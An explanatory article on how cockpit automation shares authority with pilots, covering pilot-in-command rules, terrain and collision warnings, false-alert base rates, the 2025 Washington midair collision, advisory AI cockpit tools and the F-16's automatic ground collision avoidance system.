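# Warn the pilot or take control: how aviation automation divides authority between pilot and machine

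## How cockpit systems share control with pilots

Cockpit automation covers any system that does a task a pilot would otherwise do. The best-known example is the autopilot, which moves the controls. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) also counted warning systems as automation. They studied human factors, or how people and machines perform together, at NASA's Ames Research Center. They wrote that the pilot monitors a machine that flies, while a machine that warns monitors the pilot. A designer can automate flying without automating monitoring, or the reverse.

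On most flights, the pilot and the automation do not conflict. Which of them has final authority matters when they do, or when there are only seconds to act. If an aircraft is descending towards a hillside, for example, its systems can sound an alarm and leave the crew to climb, or they can pull the nose up automatically.

### The pilot in command

Every flight has a pilot in command, who on an airliner is normally the captain. In the United States, *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, makes this person directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must send the regulator a written report only if asked. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and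 pilots, compares this power to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail.

The international rules are similar. *Pilot in command (PIC)*, an entry in the online safety reference SKYbrary, quotes the rules of the air set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency. These rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for its operation "whether manipulating the controls or not". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats the wording on authority, and the UK CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities* repeats the wording on responsibility.

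Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives airline captains full authority over the other crew members and their duties, which settles a dispute between two people in a cockpit. None of these provisions describes how the controls must respond when a computer calculates that the captain's input is dangerous.

### Flying and monitoring

An airliner's two pilots divide the work by task as well as by rank. A November 2015 safety alert from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)*, describes the division. At any moment, the pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and its energy, which is roughly its combination of speed and height. The pilot monitoring keeps track of air traffic control instructions, watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if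 necessary. To swap roles, one pilot assigns the task aloud, the other accepts it aloud, and they review the state of the aircraft. The captain, who is the pilot in command, can take either role and may be the pilot monitoring for a whole flight.

According to the FAA's 2022 guidance for airlines, *Flightpath Management*, the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". The FAA cautions airlines against policies that deal only with the use of automation, because such policies can shift responsibility for the flight path onto the equipment.

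Until 2003 the pilot monitoring was usually called the "pilot not flying". An FAA advisory committee recorded the change and listed many accidents and incidents in which poor monitoring played a part, singling out Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, wants both pilots to give monitoring more attention, including the one who is flying (*Enhancing Pilot Monitoring*, 2024).

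### Autopilots and fly-by-wire controls

Billings's 1991 NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, describes flying as nested control loops. The innermost loop keeps the wings and nose at the right angle from second to second. The next holds a heading, an altitude or a track over the ground, and the outermost manages the whole trip.

Autopilots first controlled an aircraft's attitude and later its path. The earliest only kept the wings level. The one Wiley Post carried around the world in 1933 steadied the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. Later autopilots held a heading and height that the pilot selected, and subsequent ones could also follow radio beams down to the runway. On a modern airliner, the autopilot can also take its targets from the flight management system, a computer that stores the planned route. The pilot supplies the targets, the autopilot moves the controls to meet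 them, and the pilot can disconnect it.

Fly-by-wire puts software between the pilot and the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail, even when the autopilot is off. In older aircraft, mechanical or hydraulic linkages carry the pilot's movements to these surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which commands the actuators that move the surfaces. Engineers can program the computer to make an unstable aircraft feel steady and to provide flight envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load.

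### A scale of machine authority

Researchers have long ranked automation by how much it leaves to the human. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level one the human does everything, and at level ten the computer acts and ignores the human. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

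*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in the first three and leave the last entirely to a person.

Their model, adapted to the cockpit, has seven steps. Two of them, resisting and limiting, have no counterpart among Sheridan's ten levels, which concern who chooses and performs an action. A fly-by-wire computer can also resist an action the pilot has already begun.

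1. The system shows information. An artificial horizon displays bank and pitch, which pilots in cloud cannot judge from their own sense of balance.
2. The system warns. A terrain awareness and warning system, as SKYbrary's *Terrain Avoidance and Warning System (TAWS)* (2025) defines it, gives the crew enough information and alerting to recognise dangerous terrain and take action.
3. The system advises a specific manoeuvre. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. In the basic arrangement the pilot flies it.
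4. The system resists the pilot's input. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 has soft limits: its software opposes a pilot who approaches them, and the pilot can go beyond them by applying extra force.
5. The system limits the pilot's input. The Airbus A320 has hard limits on bank, pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In normal operation no amount of force on the stick will exceed them, though the crew can remove the protection by turning off some of the flight control computers.
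6. The system acts unless the pilot cancels. Piper fitted some of its Arrow light aircraft with a device that sensed low power and low airspeed and lowered the landing gear. A pilot who wanted to fly slowly at height with the gear up had to keep pressing a bypass switch, which was awkward with both hands already busy.
7. The system acts and offers no means of cancelling. On some propeller aircraft an autofeather system detects a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to cut drag. Once the pilots have armed it for take-off, it works independently of them and gives no notice before it acts.

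Wiener and Curry recount a March 1979 accident that shows what can go wrong at the top of the scale. A Swift Aire Nord 262 had an autofeather system, which was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after the aircraft left Los Angeles, a hydraulic hose in the system's sensing mechanism broke, causing the system to feather the right propeller even though the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific.

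A system's place on the scale depends on its authority, not on how much work it does. The National Research Council takes this distinction between a machine's autonomy and its authority from the researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods. An autopilot can fly for hours unaided, but the pilot can disconnect it with a switch. Thousands of flights may never reach the A320's limits, but a pilot who reaches them cannot exceed them.

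One aircraft can also divide authority differently from system to system. The MD-11 lets the pilot overpower its flight limits, but after many equipment failures it reconfigures its own hydraulic, electrical and fuel systems. Billings quotes the manufacturer's chief of MD-11 operations on the strategy: if designers know what they want the pilot to do, "don't tell him, do it". But the company did not fully automate any action that would irreversibly reduce the aircraft's ability to complete its flight.

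### What it means for the pilot to keep control

Almost everyone in this debate wants the pilot to keep control, but the phrase has three meanings.

Sharing control can mean that the pilot starts every action. Billings calls this management by consent and gives the example of the A320's programmed descent, which does not begin until the pilot enables it. Asking for consent keeps the crew aware of what the aircraft is about to do, but pilots may come to approve each step out of habit.

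Control can also mean that the pilot can stop any action the machine takes. Under what Billings calls management by exception, the flight management system carries out the programmed flight unless the pilot objects. The MD-11's soft limits allow this kind of control, as does the Piper landing gear if the pilot has a hand free, but an armed autofeather system does not. The A320's hard limits are a borderline case because the pilot can remove them by turning off computers, but doing so is slow in an emergency. Being able to stop the machine also helps little if the pilot has not noticed what it is doing, and Billings feared that long periods with few tasks would make noticing harder.

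In its weakest sense, control means that the pilot is legally responsible for the result. The law holds a pilot in command responsible even when they aren't touching the controls, so this sense of control is compatible with all seven steps. For example, a captain is still responsible for the flight if the aircraft automatically feathers a healthy engine. An airline or manufacturer can therefore truthfully say that the pilot remains in charge, even if the pilot cannot overrule the aircraft's software.

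### Complacency, bias and unwanted alerts

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the risk of failure requires, because the system usually works. Wiener and Curry quote an airline training manager who saw it in good first officers after eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled these officers' en-route training before they took command of the older Boeing 707.

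Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Billings describes a case of each. A Delta DC-9 hit a sea wall short of the runway at Boston. Investigators believed its crew had followed steering commands from a display set to the wrong mode. At Detroit, the crew of a Northwest MD-82 apparently skipped their check of the take-off settings, and the system that should have caught the omission gave no warning.

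A false alert signals a hazard that is not there. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was accelerating to about 150 knots for take-off at Denver when its stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off. Airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. It was severely damaged and some people were injured, but no one died.

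A nuisance alert works as designed but is not needed in the circumstances. Early landing-gear warnings sounded whenever the pilot pulled back the throttles with the wheels up. Jet pilots do that routinely on a long descent, far from any runway, so designers had to make the warning depend on altitude as well. A better sensor usually fixes a false alert, while better logic fixes a nuisance alert. In the moment, a pilot may be unable to tell either from a real warning.

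### How the debate began

In 1980 Wiener and Curry argued that engineers could now automate most cockpit functions and should start asking which ones they ought to automate. They suspected that the industry had already automated too much. Alerts had also multiplied, from 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747. By 1989 the Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, was questioning the belief of the previous two decades that more automation was always better, and complained that nobody had a scientific basis for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Billings's 1991 report, written largely in response, proposed "human-centered automation", in which machines support a pilot who stays in command because the pilot bears the responsibility.

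There are now three competing views on who should have final authority. The first is that the pilot should always have it, while machines inform, warn and advise. The European pilots' association (ECA) takes this position in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, which calls the pilot's final authority "a central pillar of aviation safety". Inagaki (2018), a researcher on human-machine systems, explains the reasoning behind this view. The action a machine selects is the best one only according to the information and criteria built into the machine, so a person has to judge whether it suits the situation.

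Under the second view, the machine would take over in a few defined emergencies. Its supporters can cite the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, which Inagaki mentions. When the terrain warning sounded, the pilots pulled up at once and called for full thrust, but they did not retract the speed brakes they had been using to descend. Some aircraft already automate the response to a different hazard, mid-air collision. The Airbus A350, for example, can fly a TCAS avoidance manoeuvre itself.

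The third view is that the machine should keep gaining authority as it becomes more reliable, because a pilot who overrides it will more often be overriding a correct decision.

Leaving every decision to the pilot works only if pilots respond to genuine warnings correctly and in time. Automatic takeover in defined emergencies requires sensors that rarely indicate an emergency during normal flight. The case for giving the machine ever more authority depends on how well pilots can supervise a system that hardly ever fails, and on whether their overrides prevent more crashes than they cause.

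## The case for machines that warn and pilots who decide

Billings explained this view in seven principles of human-centred automation. The first is that the pilot, who is legally responsible for the flight, must also command it in practice. Billings called this axiomatic in civil aviation and derived the other principles from it.

A pilot in command has to be involved in the flight, whether by moving the controls or by managing the people and machines that do, and this requires information about what the aircraft is doing. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because computers fail, often in ways nobody predicted. Pilots can spot these failures only if the automation normally behaves predictably. People fail too, so Billings also wanted machines to monitor pilots. Pilot and machine each need information about what the other is about to do, because otherwise a deliberate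 action can look like a mistake.

Warning systems fit these principles well because they monitor the flight and inform the pilot but leave the pilot in command. Billings noted that terrain warnings, and the wind-shear and collision alerts that Congress had recently ordered for US airliners, were all advisory and left the crew to fly any avoidance manoeuvre. But the principles also allow automatic action. Billings accepted that a machine should take over a task that is too urgent for a person to do effectively.

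### Why the pilot should have the last word

Pilots can draw on context that the machine lacks. Billings credited people with three abilities: picking out a signal in noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming abstract concepts. These matter most in situations that no designer planned for. Billings's examples include the engine failure that crippled a United DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 and the United 747 that lost a cargo door the same year. Billings thought computers might never match this flexibility outside narrow, well-understood tasks. But Billings was judging the computers of 1991, and the argument weakens as software gets better at handling unfamiliar situations.

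Pilots may also catch a faulty warning by noticing that other instruments disagree, whereas a fault in a system that acts on its own reaches the controls directly. On the Swift Aire Nord 262, for example, the autofeather system feathered the propeller of a healthy engine. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software, acting on a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor in each aircraft, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same sensors also set off false stall warnings. On the flight before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew in the same aircraft switched off the electric trim, which the software was using to move the nose, and flew on to Jakarta with the false stall warning still active.

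Billings held that automation "must never make the situation worse". Designers can get closer to that standard by making a machine compare several sensors before it acts, so this argument counts more against badly designed takeovers than against takeovers in general.

The last argument is that someone who is responsible for an outcome should have the power to affect it. ECA takes the same side, and two reviewers from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American pilots' union, commented on Billings's drafts. But the argument shows only that responsibility and power belong together, and a legislature could move both to the airline or the manufacturer. Billings took the pilot's responsibility as given.

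### Terrain warnings

Crews sometimes fly an airworthy aircraft into a hillside, water or the ground short of a runway without realising it. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. Engineers developed the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) to prevent such accidents, and US airlines introduced it in 1975.

Its main sensor is a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the ground directly below and so measures height above the terrain instead of height above sea level. The computer combines this with the rate of descent, the positions of the landing gear and flaps, and the aircraft's position relative to the radio beam that marks the glide path to the runway. Below about 2,500 feet it checks for five conditions:

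- The aircraft is descending too fast for its height.
- The ground below is rising too quickly towards the aircraft.
- The aircraft is losing height just after take-off.
- The aircraft is close to the ground without its gear or flaps set for landing. With the gear up, the threshold is about 500 feet.
- The aircraft has dropped below the glide path.

Milder cases produce a spoken caution such as "sink rate", and the most dangerous produce the command "pull up".

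The early system's altimeter pointed straight down, so it gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. In the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew had only about 12 seconds between the warning and the impact. The system could also give no warning while a crew descended steadily, with gear and flaps set for landing, towards ground that was not a runway.

Look-ahead systems, which airlines began fitting in the late 1990s, add a stored terrain map. The computer projects the aircraft's path forward from its current position, usually taken from GPS, and compares that path with the map. It typically issues a caution about 60 seconds before the projected impact and a "pull up" warning at about 30 seconds. At 250 knots, those times correspond to roughly four and two nautical miles. The map also includes runways, and the computer accepts less clearance near them so that aircraft can land without setting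 off warnings. The older downward-looking checks keep running, which helps if the position or the map is wrong.

Billings reported that accidents of this kind fell sharply after 1975 and judged that the warnings had prevented most of them in countries that required the equipment. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because other things improved in the same years. US controllers, for example, gained radar software that alerted them when an aircraft was too low. But Billings also cited some evidence that incidents of "controlled flight toward terrain" had replaced the accidents. Some crews still headed for the ground by mistake but recovered, as one would expect if the warnings were working. Better navigation alone should have kept them from making the mistake at all. This supports giving the warnings a large share of the credit, but it does not show exactly how much.

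### How TCAS produces an advisory

A terrain warning leaves the crew to work out how steeply to climb. TCAS goes further by choosing a manoeuvre. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, give the vertical thresholds and the manoeuvres. The process runs as follows:

1. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. A transponder is a radio that replies automatically. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply usually includes the other aircraft's altitude.
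2. The computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds.
3. If the time falls below a threshold of 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory: the words "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display. The crew look for the other aircraft.
4. If the time falls below a second threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, and the computer projects that the aircraft will pass too close vertically, TCAS issues an RA. The vertical threshold is 600 feet up to an altitude of about 20,000 feet and 700 feet from there to 42,000 feet.
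5. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one does not climb into the other's climb. RAs are always vertical and never tell a pilot to turn.
6. The pilot flies the manoeuvre. A climb or descend RA usually requires at least 1,500 feet per minute, and TCAS can strengthen it to 2,500. Milder RAs tell the pilot to reduce a climb or descent, or simply not to change the current one.

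At a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, each second a pilot delays reduces separation by about 25 feet. Airlines therefore train pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even when it contradicts an air traffic controller's instruction, though not all pilots do.

TCAS falls short of Billings's principle about intentions. It has no data on the altitude at which a crew plans to level off, so it calculates as if a climbing aircraft will keep climbing. Two aircraft can therefore get an RA even when they are heading for safe levels 1,000 feet apart. Olszta and Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory analysed 36,689 RAs issued around five US cities or regions in 2008 and 2009. About 7% came from such planned level-offs. About two-thirds involved aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically, which is normal and legal between airliners and aircraft flying by visual rules. Together, these figures suggest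 that roughly three-quarters of the RAs were probably issued during normal and safe procedures.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts if the hazard is rare enough. Suppose a hazard occurs on 1 flight in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99.9% of cases and gives a false alert on 1 flight in 10,000. In a million flights, the system will almost certainly detect all ten hazards, but it will also give about 100 false alerts. Only about 1 alert in 11 will be real.

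The same calculation as a formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (hazard rate × detection rate) ÷ (hazard rate × detection rate + safe-flight rate × false-alert rate)

With these numbers, that is (0.00001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.999 + 0.99999 × 0.0001), or about 9%. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Hazard occurs on | Detection rate | False alert on | Alerts that are real |
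|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1 flight in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 100% | 1 flight in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1 flight in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 flight in 100,000 | 99.9% | 1 flight in 1,000,000 | 10 in 11 |
| 1 flight in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 flight in 10,000 | 1 in 101 |

Cutting false alerts makes a large difference, while perfect detection makes almost none. The last row shows that if other safety measures make the hazard ten times rarer, the same warning system becomes much less believable.

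A pilot should usually respond even when only 1 alert in 11 is real, because ignoring one real terrain warning can kill everyone on board, while ten unnecessary climbs waste fuel and time. Ignoring the alert would make sense only if an unnecessary response did more than a tenth as much harm as the accident. An unnecessary response is more likely to be that harmful on the runway, where abandoning a fast take-off is itself dangerous, as the Texas International crew found at Denver.

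Pilots' trust in an alert also depends on their experience with it. In the first example, a pilot who makes 10,000 flights in a career would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one false alert, but less than a 10% chance of getting a real one. Billings warned that distrust can become so ingrained that it defeats the purpose of a device. He wrote of the "tragic results" when crews disbelieved genuine warnings from early GPWS units that had given too many false alarms. When TCAS was new, a few odd RAs led some in the industry to suggest turning off the RA function until its software was fully dependable.

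The base-rate problem is also an argument against automatic takeover. If a machine with the same error rate acted on every alert, it would make ten unnecessary manoeuvres for each necessary one. A pilot can dismiss some of the false alerts, but doing so takes time, and the pilot may dismiss a real one.

Designers can reduce false alerts by making the detector less sensitive, but it then misses more hazards. More complex logic can reduce both false alerts and missed hazards, although Billings thought the extra complexity made systems less reliable. Better data is often more useful. With a terrain database, the computer can distinguish a runway from a hillside, which it cannot do with a radio altimeter alone.

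Designers can also adjust how much a warning requires of the pilot according to the danger. TCAS gives a traffic advisory before an RA, and Olszta and Olson found that about 85% of RAs in normal 500-foot and 1,000-foot encounters told pilots only to adjust or monitor their vertical speed. They concluded that TCAS was mostly working as intended, because such RAs draw attention to nearby traffic without disrupting the flight. This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not show that pilots who receive many unneeded RAs will keep taking them seriously.

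Finally, designers can switch alerts off where most of them would be unnecessary. TCAS does this near the ground.

### The Washington collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision but no RA, because it suppresses RAs below 900 feet during a descent.

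The head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, gave Congress the board's analysis in February 2026. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the jet was at about 450 feet and turning to line up with runway 33 when the advisory sounded. The captain was flying the turn while the first officer monitored the approach and probably watched another aircraft that was about to take off across their path.

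The "Traffic, traffic" alert gives no direction, so the first officer would have had to check a display and then search outside to find the helicopter. For the next nine seconds the Black Hawk was almost indistinguishable from the city lights behind it, and because it was on a collision course it hardly moved across the windscreen. The crew reacted about one second before impact. Under the airline's manual, crews were not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Many of the airline's pilots whom the NTSB interviewed did not know the height below which TCAS stops giving RAs, so they could have taken the absence of an RA as reassurance.

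The helicopter's crew had twice told the controller that they had the jet in sight and would avoid it. Shortly before the collision the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction.

The controller had a warning system too, and it illustrates the base-rate problem. It sounds when two aircraft appear to be in conflict, and investigators could hear it behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half-hour before the crash. A 2007 study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, cited by Homendy, estimated that 81–87% of such alerts were nuisance alerts. In the airspace around airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of them. No loss of separation followed in those cases, so ignoring the alerts was reasonable. But the most urgent alert looked and sounded the same as the others. On the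 night of the collision, the controller was talking to another helicopter and responded about six seconds after the alert began.

In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB criticised the FAA for a helicopter route that ran beneath an active approach path, and both the FAA and the Army for missing repeated signs of danger. It did not blame the collision mainly on cockpit equipment, but its simulations show how much difference better warnings might have made.

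One simulation gave the jet ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The crew would have heard "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and another alert 35 seconds before it. The Black Hawk was not actually broadcasting its position, so a real system would have had to get it from another source, such as ground radar.

Another simulation tested ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS for airliners. As currently designed, it would have given a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no RA, because it has the same height limits as TCAS. When the NTSB changed the software to allow RAs down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. Fitting only the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version for rotorcraft that is still in development, cut the risk by more than half. These figures come from one encounter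 and depend on pilots following the advice. They do not measure how many unnecessary RAs a lower limit would cause on ordinary approaches, so the NTSB asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible before requiring it.

The collision shows a weakness in warnings, because a crew may be too busy to respond to one that only prompts them to look for traffic. It is weaker evidence for automatic takeover. TCAS had suppressed its RAs that night, so the pilots' authority to refuse an instruction made no difference, and an aircraft that flew RAs automatically would have done nothing either.

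### New rules on cockpit traffic and runway alerts

Lawmakers have responded mainly by trying to put more information in the cockpit. On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced a deal on the ROTOR Act. Aircraft in busy US airspace must already broadcast their position (ADS-B Out). Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that the bill would also require these aircraft to carry ADS-B In by the end of 2031. It would also stop the military from using an exemption meant for sensitive missions to avoid broadcasting on routine and training flights. The House and Senate still have to pass the final text.

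The deal is less definite about collision avoidance. An earlier House bill would have required airliners to move straight to ACAS Xa, as AIN (2026) reported in March. It would also have made the FAA evaluate lower height limits for advisories, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). According to Walsh, the December agreement directs the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xa and Xr. ALPA, the pilots' union, has called the 2031 deadline too slow, according to FOD News' *House Passes ALERT Act 396-10*. The union wants more machine assistance here, and sooner, in a form that leaves the crew in control.

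Cockpit alerts are also spreading to runways. Honeywell's SURF-A system gives pilots a spoken and visual alert when they are on a collision course on or near the runway. Daleo (2026) reports in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* that Honeywell and the city's aviation department plan a trial of the system at three Phoenix airports, including its use with ground vehicles.

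### AI assistants that advise

Some companies are now applying the same division of authority to AI. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. It shares its name with FOR-DEC, a decision-making method that some airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews can trace the software's reasoning (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

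The assistant could give a crew some of the context that Billings thought only people could supply. For example, after a system failure, it might compare airports by weather, runway length and distance while the pilots fly. It is much less suited to an emergency like the one over Washington, because nobody can check a chain of reasoning in 19 seconds.

Billings worried in 1991 that as automation becomes more adaptive, pilots find it harder to predict its behavior and to tell when it has gone wrong. Traceable reasoning partly addresses this worry, because an explanation can help pilots catch a mistake. But a fluent explanation of a bad option could also make them more likely to accept it, which would be a new form of automation bias.

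There is little public evidence so far that FOR-DEC AI improves decisions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which is drafting rules for AI in aviation, chose it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a September 2026 competition, and conference attendees voted on the medals. Its selection is a sign of industry interest but does not show whether crews make better decisions with it.

Other products would help pilots notice hazards. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) describes PilotEye, Daedalean's computer-vision system for detecting hazards such as other aircraft, and a virtual safety pilot from Merlin, a Boston company that also plans autonomous flight. Merlin's plans show that an assistant can be a step towards a machine with more authority. The base-rate calculation applies directly to PilotEye, so a high detection rate would mean little without a very low rate of false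 alerts, including at night against city lights.

A convincing test of any of these assistants would compare crews with and without it in a simulator. The assistant should sometimes give wrong advice, so that researchers can count how often pilots follow it.

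## The case for machines that take control in an emergency

A warning works only if the pilot can respond to it. Fighter pilots sometimes pass out in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and an airline crew can pass out if the cabin loses pressure. Other pilots are conscious but disoriented, or so absorbed in a task that they miss the warning. Some emergencies leave even an alert pilot too little time to act. Even Billings accepted automatic action in such cases.

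Automatic takeover can be justified even if computers don't have better judgment than pilots, as long as the computer can recognise the emergency from measurements such as height and speed, and the same response is almost always right. An aircraft about to hit a hillside is a good example, because it nearly always needs to level its wings and climb. A warning during take-off is a harder case, because stopping can be as dangerous as continuing.

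The F-16 fighter provides the best evidence that warnings alone can fail. Amy Burns, who managed collision-avoidance research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the aircraft without changing its accident rate per flight hour. Some pilots were unable to respond. Others ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground.

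Burns was explaining why the Air Force needed a new system. A flat accident rate could also hide some benefit from the warnings if the flying became more dangerous over the same years. At airlines, accidents of this kind fell sharply after terrain warnings arrived. But airline pilots rarely dive towards the ground or pass out from acceleration, and a second pilot can respond if the first does not. The case for automatic takeover is therefore stronger in a single-seat fighter than in an airliner.

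### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls a fighter upright and pulls it away from the ground. AFRL, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed it, and the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. It works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, GPS and inertial navigation place the aircraft on the map.
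2. The computer scans the terrain ahead and turns it into a side-on profile, keeping only the highest point at each distance.
3. The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The predicted path has a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of 5g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. The prediction allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust, as Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, explains.
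4. As long as this escape path clears the terrain, the system leaves the controls alone.
5. When the escape path is about to touch the terrain, arrowheads converge on the pilot's head-up display and a warning sounds. The system then takes control and flies the recovery.
6. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot gets control back.

Auto GCAS projects the escape path the aircraft could still fly, whereas an airliner's terrain warning projects the aircraft's current path. A pilot can therefore dive steeply at a target without triggering Auto GCAS, provided there is still room to pull out.

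The engineers measure that room as available reaction time, the number of seconds a recovery could still wait before it would be too late. In flight tests at many dive and bank angles, Burns's team found that pilots flying towards the ground did not like to let this time fall below about 1.5 seconds. The team set Auto GCAS to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left, when a pilot still heading for the ground is very probably in trouble. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 840 feet per second, or less than 700 feet in 0.8 seconds, and a pilot could not notice a warning and recover in time.

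Waiting this long also deals well with the base-rate problem. An early warning sounds while many pilots still intend to pull up, so it produces many nuisance alerts. By the last second, nearly all of those pilots have already pulled up, so few interventions are unnecessary. But waiting leaves little margin for errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted path.

Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, lists the design requirements in order of priority:

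1. Do no harm. The system should act only if it is reasonably certain not to make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It should not interfere with normal flying.
3. Prevent collisions.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, in which the FAA VAIL Project introduces an open-source version, explains the consequences of ranking collision prevention last. The computer disables itself if it cannot confirm that its attitude sensors are correct, because it might otherwise fly the aircraft into the ground. If it interrupts normal flying too often, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection. The ranking means accepting some crashes that a more aggressive system might have prevented.

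Auto GCAS has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. Pilots can also help the recovery by pulling harder, and the first pilot it saved pulled seven g. The developers disagreed about how easily pilots should be able to override it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the test team at first let pilots override the system at any time, because they insisted on final authority. Testing changed the team's mind. Skoog said that even a slight override in the wrong direction would send the aircraft through its minimum altitude. A disoriented pilot is especially likely to make that mistake.

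Pilots who realise they are disoriented can also start a recovery themselves. On the F-35, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to act and takes over if the pilot does not respond, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

In its most recent count, Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the company's Israeli subsidiary, gave these figures when announcing a sale to the Israeli Air Force, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives lower figures of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, possibly because it is older.

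Two of the saves happened over Nevada in 2020. In January, a pilot passed out at 15,800 feet, and Auto GCAS took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. In July, another passed out at 17,000 feet, and the system acted at about 4,000 feet. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science, for its article *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, that the pilots' own actions would have come too late. These cases are convincing because a warning could not have helped either pilot until they woke up.

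Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornet and Growler jets. Airliners and light aircraft are harder to protect because they cannot climb as steeply as fighters. They can often turn away from a mountain they could not climb over, so the computer has to compare at least three escape paths: straight ahead, left and right.

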